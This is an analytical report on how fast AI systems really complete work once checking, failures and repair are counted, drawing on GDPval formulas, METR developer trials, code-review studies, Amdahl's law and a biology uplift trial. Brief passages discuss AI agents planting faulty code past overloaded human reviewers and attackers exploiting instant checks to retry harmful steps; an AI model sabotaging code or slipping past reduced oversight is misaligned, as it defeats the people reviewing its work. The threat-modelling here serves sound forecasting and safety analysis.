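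*AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that the project's team also updated one review in 20 minutes. The fair comparison would be with the time people need for the same update, since an update starts from a finished review. Dividing a work-year by 20 minutes instead gives an inflated ratio of 6,000.

The evidence on accuracy is stronger than the evidence on speed. The developers tested otto-SR against graduate-level researchers. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the full study, reports these results in its abstract. Sensitivity is the share of relevant papers the screener kept, and specificity is the share of irrelevant papers it rejected.

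| Measure | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy of extracted data | 93.1% | 79.7% |

In the Cochrane reviews, the system found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64. With the additions, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Two people checked every discrepancy before the developers accepted these findings. If the two days exclude that checking, a trustworthy result took longer. The revised abstract no longer mentions two days or 12 work-years, so estimates should not rely heavily on either figure.

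Other tests have found AI weaker at writing literature reviews than at screening studies for them. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, which covered two questions about liver disease, models kept 82 to 93 per cent of the relevant studies and rejected 95 to 99 per cent of the irrelevant ones. They were also good at rating manuscripts, but the ones they wrote fell short. Newer research agents can search the web and write a report with references in one run, which could in principle cover most of the review process. Few studies have timed these agents against people on the same reviews.

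### Ratios by type and length of task

The table lists the main results in order of approximate human time. The fourth column adds the human work the researchers measured, such as writing a specification or reviewing the output.

| Work | Human time | Raw time ratio | Ratio with known human work added | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from one paper | 36 minutes, measured | 81 | 2.6 | 89 to 91% agreement with people |
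| Computer jobs completed by both sides | about $25 of freelance work, timed | 8.5 | not measured | agents 47%, people 85%, over all jobs |
| Smallest building project | 8 hours, reported | about 50 | 6.5 | 79% of runs on all projects passed |
| Largest building project | 160 hours, reported | about 1,000 | 130 | 79% of runs on all projects passed |
| Port of Bun, for each copy | 6,000 hours, estimated | about 0.4 to 1.6 | not measured | 19 known faults, since fixed |
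| Updating 12 medical reviews, all copies together | 24,000 hours, estimated | 500 | not measured | 93% accuracy in extracting data |

AI's advantage doesn't rise or fall steadily with the length of the job. The highest ratio comes from a 160-hour project and the lowest from a 6,000-hour one. The quality of the human figures declines as the jobs get longer, from timings to reported hours to estimates, so the table couldn't show a reliable trend even if there were one.

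The type of work seems to matter more. Ratios are highest for extraction, where the model reads a document and fills in a form, because it can take in the whole text at once and has little to wait for. They are lower when an agent has to find files, run other programs and repair its own mistakes. Including the human work lowers the extraction ratio to nearly what ordinary productivity software might achieve.

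The best timed evidence for an agent doing varied computer work that it can complete is the comparison with freelancers, in which agents were about 8.5 times as fast. This is consistent with METR, which describes agents as typically "several times faster" on tasks they complete. Those agents date from 2025, and newer ones may be quicker or may reason for longer. The Bun port and the otto-SR update are not enough to support a scenario in which a single agent does a long job 100 or more times as fast as a human. Both figures depend on estimated human time, and the port's speed came mostly from running many copies.

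## Adding failures, checking and repair

A raw time ratio counts the time until the AI system finishes, while a net ratio counts the time until somebody has an acceptable result. ChatGPT extracted data from medical papers 81 times faster than humans, but adding checking time alone reduced that to 2.6 times. OpenAI has done a similar calculation for a much wider range of office work and has published its formulas.

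### Ninety times faster, or 1.12

GDPval is OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) analysed the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public. The professionals who wrote these tasks from their own work reported a mean time of 404 minutes per task.

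Experts in the same occupation then compared unlabeled work from the models and the professionals. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues use this figure as the time a person would need to review a model's work before relying on it.

Let H be the human time for the task, A the model's running time, C the time to check the result, and p the share of results good enough to use. If the expert gives the model one try and does the whole task by hand when the result falls short, the average time is

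T₁ = A + C + (1 − p) × H

If the expert allows up to n tries, checking each one, before doing the task by hand, the average is

Tₙ = (A + C) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p + (1 − p)ⁿ × H

The fraction in the middle is the average number of tries. An expert who never gives up needs 1/p tries on average, so the time comes to (A + C) / p. The net time ratio is H divided by whichever of these times applies. Patwardhan and colleagues report these ratios for four OpenAI models, with the last column for an expert who never gives up:

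| Model | Success rate | Raw time ratio | Net ratio, one try | Net ratio, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The GPT-5 figures are easy to reproduce. A raw ratio of 90 means that the model ran for 404 / 90, or about 4.5 minutes. With one try, the expert spends 4.5 minutes waiting and 109 minutes reviewing. The model fails 61 per cent of the time, and the expert then has to do the 404-minute task, which adds an average of 246.4 minutes. The total is 359.9 minutes, which gives a ratio of 404 / 359.9, or 1.12. With repeated tries, each round takes 113.5 minutes and the expert needs an average of 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, rounds, for a total of 291 minutes and a ratio of 1.39.

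GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table on raw time, at about 74 seconds per task, but the worst on net time. An expert who kept using it until it succeeded would need eight rounds on average and spend nearly 15 hours on a job that takes under seven without AI.

The formulas also show that trying the model saves time only if p is greater than (A + C) / H, which for GPT-5 is 113.5 / 404, or 28 per cent. This break-even point is the same for one try and for many. GPT-4o's p is well below it, and o4-mini's is barely above it.

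### A model that never fails

If GPT-5 produced acceptable work every time, the expert would still have to review it, so each task would take 113.5 minutes and the net ratio would be about 3.6. If the model also ran instantly, the ratio would be 3.7. Doubling the speed of the real GPT-5 would raise its ratio with repeated tries only from 1.39 to 1.42. When human review takes this long, a forecaster can almost ignore generation speed.

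Success rates have risen a lot since GPT-5. The rates in the next table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) and count ties with the expert as successes. The net ratios are new calculations that keep the human time at 404 minutes and assume review still takes 109 minutes.

The models' running times are less certain. OpenAI said GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was more than 11 times as fast as experts, which implies that it ran for at most 36.7 minutes. That is much longer than GPT-5's 4.5 minutes, but still short compared with the review time. The lower figure in each range is based on 36.7 minutes and the higher one on 4.5.

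| Model | Wins or ties | Net ratio, one try | Net ratio, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.5 to 1.6 | 1.9 to 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 1.8 to 2.1 | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 1.9 to 2.2 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.0 to 2.3 | 2.4 to 3.0 |

The success rate more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the net ratio roughly doubled too. But the best case for GPT-5.5 is already close to the limit of 3.6, so further gains in quality can't raise the ratio much unless review gets shorter.

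How ties are counted affects whether these figures are comparable with the 2025 ones. Patwardhan and colleagues define a success as a result the expert rated better than the human's, which would exclude ties. But their 39.0 per cent for GPT-5 is almost the same as the 38.8 per cent in an OpenAI table, reproduced in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, which counts wins and ties together. The 2025 analysis therefore probably counted ties too. That rule is more sensible for this purpose, since work as good as an expert's wouldn't need to be redone.

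Newer models don't have comparable figures. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, on an internal second version of GDPval with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model scored 6.2 points above its predecessor, but that gain doesn't show how often it matches a person. Newer models don't always do better on such work. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on its own adaptation of GDPval, using the Elo scale from chess. At that gap, the lower-rated model would win about 44 per cent of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

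Success rates are also far lower on work that comes with less guidance. GDPval requests include all the context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released a harder test called GDPx. Agents have up to eight hours and must find the relevant facts themselves, in one case among about 2,000 files. The best model passed 12 per cent of the tasks, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. At that rate, using the model saves time only if running it and checking the result take less than 12 per cent of the time a person needs for the job.

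### What the formulas leave out

Review time matters most, and 109 minutes may be too high an estimate. It is the average for reviewers who were seeing a task for the first time and also had to compare the model's work with someone else's. Patwardhan and colleagues expect users to review faster as they get used to a task, and to improve the model's chances on later tries by telling it what went wrong. Halving the review time to 54.5 minutes would raise GPT-5's ratio with repeated tries from 1.39 to 2.7, and the limit for a model that never fails from 3.6 to 6.8.

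The comparison also understates the model's speedup because it includes no time for reviewing the human's work. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes reviewing the professional's version, the human total would be 513 minutes, and the speedup limit for a model that never fails would be 4.5.

The formulas assume that the expert discards every failed draft and starts again, but in practice people often repair it. If repair took half as long as doing the task from scratch, GPT-5's ratio after one try would rise from 1.12 to 1.7. Many of the failures were also usable without repair. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing results, and they rated about 29 per cent as bad or catastrophic. In about 23 per cent of cases, they preferred the model's version to the professional's. The rest, nearly half, were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If those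 shares hold for all of GPT-5's failures, about 82 per cent of its work was usable. For someone content with usable work, the ratio would then be 2.2 after one try and 2.9 after repeated tries.

Other simplifications make the model look faster than it is. The published ratios combine an average success rate with an average task length, but models succeed less often on longer tasks, and failures on those tasks take longer to redo. Suppose each attempt takes 113.5 minutes to run and review, whatever the task. Half the tasks take an expert 100 minutes and the model succeeds on 60 per cent of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds on 18 per cent. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39 per cent, but the ratio after one try falls from 1.12 to 0.95, so using the model on every task wastes time. All of that loss comes from the short tasks, which the expert could finish by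 hand in less time than an attempt takes. On the long tasks the model saves about 2 per cent. Short tasks are probably quicker to review, which would reduce the loss.

The formula for repeated tries also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon. An expert who kept having the model retry tasks like those would review one failed attempt after another and never get a correct result.

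The human time is also uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues use 404 minutes in the speed analysis, but their summary of the same 220 tasks gives a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes), and they don't explain the difference. With the longer time, GPT-5's ratios would be 1.24 and 1.96.

Finally, the analysis leaves out the time lost to rare disasters. The experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. Because GPT-5 failed 61 per cent of the time, about one task in 55 ended in catastrophe. A user who skipped review would save 109 minutes a task, but if each catastrophe took about 100 hours to put right, the repairs would cancel out that saving, even before counting the less serious failures. In medicine or engineering, a single error could do far more harm than that. A user who leaves other people to deal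 with the damage still saves the 109 minutes.

### When a program does the checking

GPT-5's low net ratios depend on a person spending nearly two hours on each attempt. If a program could instead tell instantly and without error whether a result was acceptable, and GPT-5 kept trying until one passed, a failed attempt would take 4.5 minutes rather than 113.5. The average time to an acceptable result would be 4.5 / 0.39, or 11.5 minutes, and the net ratio would be about 35.

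With a 39 per cent success rate, GPT-5 is 1.39 times as fast as an expert when a person checks the work and 35 times as fast when a program does. If the check is free and instant, the net ratio is the raw ratio multiplied by the success rate. This changes which models look dangerous. GPT-4o more than doubled the expert's time under human review, but with an instant check it would be 41 times as fast as the expert, slightly ahead of GPT-5, and o3 would be 57 times as fast. A threat model that ignores small, fast models because they usually fail may be wrong wherever failure is easy to detect.

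Automatic checks also make it practical to run many attempts at once. If ten copies of GPT-5 each had an independent 39 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.3 per cent of the time, and the result would be ready in 4.5 minutes, the time one run takes. A lone human reviewer would need 18 hours to review all ten results.

Real checks are slower and less reliable than this. If the check took five minutes, the ratio for GPT-5 would fall from 35 to 17. If it accepted one in ten bad results, about one in seven of the results that passed would be bad. That share can be higher with software tests. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' code that had passed the tests.

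Automatic checks for office work are weaker still. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to judge GDPval results, and it agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71 per cent). But experts who disagree on almost three comparisons in ten are an unreliable check. The model also works by picking the better of two pieces of work, so a user with only one can't use it.

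Threat models therefore have to specify how the actor finds out whether a step has worked. In some harmful tasks, such as guessing a password, an agent can see whether an attempt worked and try again without asking anyone. The raw ratio multiplied by the success rate is a reasonable first estimate for these tasks, provided that failed attempts don't alert the defenders. Other steps take longer to check. Someone following faulty laboratory instructions may not discover the mistake until weeks of physical work have failed, and writing the instructions faster doesn't shorten that work.

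An actor may also skip review. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages can learn from the replies which ones worked, and loses almost nothing when a message fails. A hospital or a power company can't skip review in its own work, so the same model could speed up an attacker much more than the organisation defending itself. But skipping review works badly for plans with many dependent steps. If each step has an 82 per cent chance of being usable and none are checked, a ten-step plan works about 14 per cent of the time.

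### Trials with software developers

GDPval's net ratios come from formulas, but METR has tried to measure the effect directly by timing experienced programmers with and without AI. Its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The recorded times included checking and repair, because the developers stopped only when they had finished the task.

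Before they began, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Their measured times were 19 per cent longer with AI, a net ratio of 0.84. The tools were those of early 2025, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result no longer describes what AI does for programmers. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

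METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI and the new developers 4 per cent less, which are net ratios of 1.22 and 1.04. The plausible ranges are 0.92 to 1.6 for the returning developers and 0.92 to 1.18 for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

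METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours. One participant never finished any of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

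All of this removes the tasks and people with the most to gain, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis on a web forum, estimates speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent under different assumptions, some deliberately chosen to favour AI. Even the top of that range is far below any raw time ratio for coding agents. But the reanalysis can't rule out much larger gains for people who have built their working day around agents, because few of them would join such a trial.

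Task time has also become hard to define, because some developers set an agent going and worked on something else until it finished. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends another ten giving instructions and checking, the task takes 50 minutes of clock time but ten minutes of labour. If the developer would have needed 100 minutes alone, the net ratio is 2 by clock time and 10 by labour. The clock-time ratio is suited to estimating when an attack will be ready, and the labour ratio to comparing how much human work is needed.

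METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. It has also turned to surveys. In the one it published in May (METR, 2026), it asked separately about speed and the value of what people produce, since AI may lead them to do more tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR calls surveys flawed but useful, and its own first trial gives good reason to be cautious about them.

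### What happens when nobody can keep up

If AI makes code faster to write but not to review, unreviewed code should pile up at a company that adopts AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the main code.

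Output did double, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after adopting AI with that of coworkers over the same months, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The code changes also got larger, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

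The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but its pool of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by having software do reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

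The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So there is little sign that people became faster at careful review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author, though the labelled work may have been harder in other ways.

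Less human review didn't cause any obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusual numbers of bug fixes. The automated reviewers may have been good enough, or the human reviewers may not have been catching much before. He et al. claim only that there was no sudden drop, since their measures would miss security holes, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. They studied one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

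Programmers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

These findings affect which net ratio a scenario should use. Assuming full human review gives a ratio of perhaps 2 or 3, but an organisation under pressure to produce more may cut the review. Its net ratio then moves closer to the raw ratio, and fewer people read what the agents write. A scenario in which reviewers catch an AI company's agents planting faulty code should therefore specify how many changes a person reads and how long they have for each.

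## From faster tasks to faster projects

A net time ratio describes a single task. Most projects contain many tasks, and AI can greatly speed up some while the others take as long as before. The flood insurance project, for example, finished only 1.1 times as fast. A formula from computer engineering gives the overall speed-up for any mix of fast and slow steps.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up the work that fills 80 of them. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the 80 days become eight and the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6. If AI is 100 times as fast, the 80 days become 0.8 and the speed-up is 4.8. Even if AI does the work instantly, the other 20 days remain, so the project can be at most five times as fast.

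More generally, if AI speeds up a share p of the project's time by a factor of s, the new time is (1 − p) + p/s of the old one. The project speed-up, S, is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1 / (1 − p).

| Share of time AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
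|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making AI 100 times as fast as humans, rather than 10 times, changes little in the top two rows but a great deal in the bottom two.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design. If producing candidate designs takes 20 per cent of the time and AI does it 20 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.235 times as fast. These figures are illustrative, not measured. According to the paper, the formula rules out extrapolating from one fast step to the whole project, but it doesn't rule out broad productivity gains from AI.

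Two mistakes are easy to make with the formula. One is to count review twice, by using a net time ratio for s and also listing review among the slow steps. The other is to measure p on a project that already uses AI. If thinking took half of a project's time and AI then made the thinking ten times faster, thinking would take only 9 per cent of the shortened project. An estimator who used 9 per cent for p would wrongly conclude that AI hardly speeds up the project.

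### Dividing up a project

The steps in a project can be divided into thinking, computing, waiting for other people, and physical work. Thinking includes reading, planning, writing and analysis, and is the only kind of step that faster text generation shortens directly. Computing covers simulations, test runs and anything else the team must wait for a machine to finish. Waiting for other people includes waiting for a manager, a supplier or a regulator. Physical work includes manufacture, transport and growing things.

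The best evidence for how a project's time divides among thinking, computing, waiting and physical steps is the dated record of a similar project that people have finished. Machine logs show the computing time, the gaps between requests and replies show the waiting time, and delivery notes and workshop records help with the physical steps. The estimator can estimate thinking time by asking how much sooner each step would have ended if everyone involved had immediately known what to do. Subtracting the other three from the total would overstate thinking time, because the remainder would include forgotten delays.

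Surveys of working time are easier to find but harder to use, because they define coding differently. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers at Microsoft reported spending about 11 per cent of their week on coding, 12 per cent on meetings and communication, 9 per cent on debugging, 6 per cent on designing systems and 5 per cent on reviewing code. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects other surveys, which put active coding at up to 16 per cent, or more than 60 per cent if "coding" includes related work such as debugging. AI could speed up a developer's work by at most 1.12 times if p is 11 per cent, and 2.5 times if p is 60 per cent. The right definition depends on what the AI system can do. A system that codes, debugs, designs and reviews would cover 31 per cent of the week at Microsoft, which limits the speedup to 1.45 times.

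These surveys also measure working time, not elapsed time. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), most respondents spent no more than five hours a week reviewing code. The vast majority of code authors heard back within a week, but many waited four to seven days for a first response. A review that takes an hour of work can therefore add days to a project.

### A worked example

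In this example with invented numbers, a small team develops a sensor that measures river levels for flood warnings. Each step has to finish before the next one starts.

| Step | Kind | Working days before | With thinking 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the sensor and write its software | thinking | 40 | 4 |
| Simulate how it behaves in a flood | computing | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for a supplier to deliver parts | waiting for people | 15 | 15 |
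| Test it in a river | physical | 25 | 25 |
| Analyse the results | thinking | 10 | 1 |
| Total | | 100 | 55 |

Thinking takes half of the time, so p is 50 per cent. Making it 10 times faster cuts the project from 100 days to 55, a speed-up of 1.8. Making it 100 times faster would save another 4.5 days, while halving the time the river test takes would save 12.5.

In reality, some steps run side by side. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that elapsed time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Suppose someone also writes a user manual during the river test. AI could write it in an hour, but the project would finish on the same day because the manual wasn't delaying it.

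Now suppose the river test needs a permit that won't arrive until day 60 of the project. Before AI, this didn't matter, because the sensor wasn't ready until day 65. With AI, the sensor is ready on day 29, but the team has to wait 31 days for the permit. The test and analysis then take 26 days, so the project takes 86 days and the speed-up is 1.16 instead of 1.8. Applying Amdahl's law to the old critical path can overestimate the speed-up because it leaves out delays like the permit, which didn't hold up the original project.

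### Why extra copies help less and less

Amdahl's law also applies to running more copies of a model, where p is the share of the work that copies can do in parallel and s is the number of copies.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving teams of one to five AI agents 20 small programming tasks. In the first version, 18 of the tasks were independent; in the second, ten formed a chain; and in the third, 16 depended on one another. The researchers treated these versions as 90, 50 and 20 per cent parallel, so by Amdahl's law five agents could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

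When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained most on the independent tasks and almost nothing on the most dependent ones. Even on the independent tasks, teams of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit, though teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below it. The median speed-up over all runs was 1.36. When the agents chose their own tasks, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent.

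The self-organised agents edited the same files at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started tasks before the ones they depended on were ready. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, against four for teams with assigned tasks. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything. Coordination gets harder as teams grow, because five agents form ten pairs that might need to talk, while the 64 copies that worked on Bun at the peak form 2,016. A coordinator reduces the links to roughly one per agent. But fixed assignments make every agent wait for the slowest one, and Mieczkowski and colleagues found longer delays of this kind in the teams with assigned tasks.

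Adding agents also increases token use more than it increases speed. On the tasks whose parts depended most on each other, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, on average, and finished 1.13 times as fast.

These experiments used short tasks, small teams and dependencies set in advance. Other experiments use more agents but measure success instead of time. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), teams of two did 15 to 49 per cent worse than a single agent that had all the information, and teams of 50 did 80 to 100 per cent worse on the harder tasks. That design puts teams at a disadvantage, since nobody would normally split up information that one agent could hold. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found a milder effect. Going from 10 to 20 agents raised the total number of finished tasks for most models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per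 cent.

Copies are more useful when there are many separate jobs to do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this to Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law. Gustafson assumed that people who get more processors take on more work in the same time, instead of finishing the old work sooner. A team with 50 unrelated sensors to design could keep 50 copies busy, though each sensor would still need its own river test.

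### When people reorganise the work

All these calculations keep the list of steps fixed. In practice, people have a reason to change a step that is holding up the project. The sensor team could apply for its permit earlier, order parts that the supplier has in stock, and replace part of the river test with simulations. If that cut the wait for parts to five days and the river test to ten, without lengthening the simulations, the project would take 30 days. That is a speed-up of 3.3, compared with a limit of 2 when AI sped up only the thinking.

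Economists make a version of the same argument. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several growth models in which research steps that are hard to improve limit what AI can add. It also cites one in which growth can accelerate without limit despite these bottlenecks, provided automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In terms of Amdahl's law, p would have to keep rising towards 100 per cent.

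There is some evidence that p changes. The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its code review to AI and, late in the study, began approving some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for human review. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* suggest that a growing volume of code may lead developers to use AI for reviews. MIT IDE's *GenAI and the nature of work* (2025) reports that when leading open-source developers got access to GitHub's coding assistant, coding rose by 5.4 per cent as a share of their activity and project management fell by 10 per cent.

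The change may be less widespread than one company makes it seem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it.

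### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's effect on coding reaches the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI too. They studied three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task.

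The table gives the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
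| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

The two headline figures cover slightly different tools, because the autonomous agents couldn't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent. By Amdahl's law, if making one part of the work 2.4 times as fast makes the whole 1.3 times as fast, that part must have taken about 40 per cent of the original time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 65 per cent. This calculation is rough, since the study counted output per week and didn't time any project from start to finish. A developer could release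 more software without finishing any one program sooner.

The size of the coding effect is also uncertain. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and people often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy. To check for this, the researchers looked at two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect, but adopters of the other, Docker, had 23 per cent more commits in the long run. The percentages also give a developer with one commit a week as much weight as one with 20. Among the most active quarter of developers, interactive agents raised commits by 62 per cent, compared with 109 per cent overall. The release figures cover only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption.

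The results partly support the idea that people and AI can get around bottlenecks. Interactive agents raised releases twice as much as autocomplete did, though the autocomplete figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Demirer and colleagues also used the autocomplete results to predict what agents would do if they only wrote code. Interactive agents did much better than predicted on commits and pull requests, so they were probably helping with those later steps directly. The adopters in the study started using agents in 2025, and newer agents may help with more of the later steps.

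Organisations may also need time to adjust. In Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an MIT Sloan article, Demirer attributes the limits to ways of working designed before AI. He recommends making teams smaller, so they spend less time coordinating, and moving people to the final steps of the process.

Removing one bottleneck can expose another. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have had no attention to spare for them.

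### Work that can't go faster

Reorganising is hardest where natural processes limit the speed of work, as in the biological projects that Amodei expects to have a minimum duration. But even here, AI could save time by preventing failures. Suppose one attempt at an experiment takes three weeks, nearly all of it spent waiting for growth, and a worker needs four attempts, or 12 weeks. A model that answers questions instantly but doesn't improve the work would save almost nothing. If its advice reduced the number of attempts to two, it would save six weeks without speeding up any physical step.

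*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus, and the main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

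Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. AI could plausibly have multiplied the completion rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. The researchers had planned for far higher completion rates, of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

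Other results were more favourable to AI. People with access to AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also tended to get further through the steps. An analysis the researchers added afterwards pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

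The trial found a clear difference in speed on one task, which people with AI completed about six days earlier on average and with fewer attempts. That average counts people who never finished as if they had taken until the end of the study, so it reflects a higher success rate as well as faster work. The researchers found no significant difference in time for the core sequence or for any other task. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so its result is weak evidence either way. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat the times as a sign of how efficiently people worked overall, not of how long each task took.

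People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but they asked for the right materials about as often. AI seems to have sped up their planning without preventing the mistakes that waste laboratory time.

The trial didn't measure how fast an AI system works, because people did all the laboratory work and the models only gave advice. It also can't show how much time AI would save an expert, who is more likely to notice bad advice, or how much newer models would help a beginner. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the results don't include the time someone starting from nothing would need to get them.

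## Speed in scenarios of automated AI research

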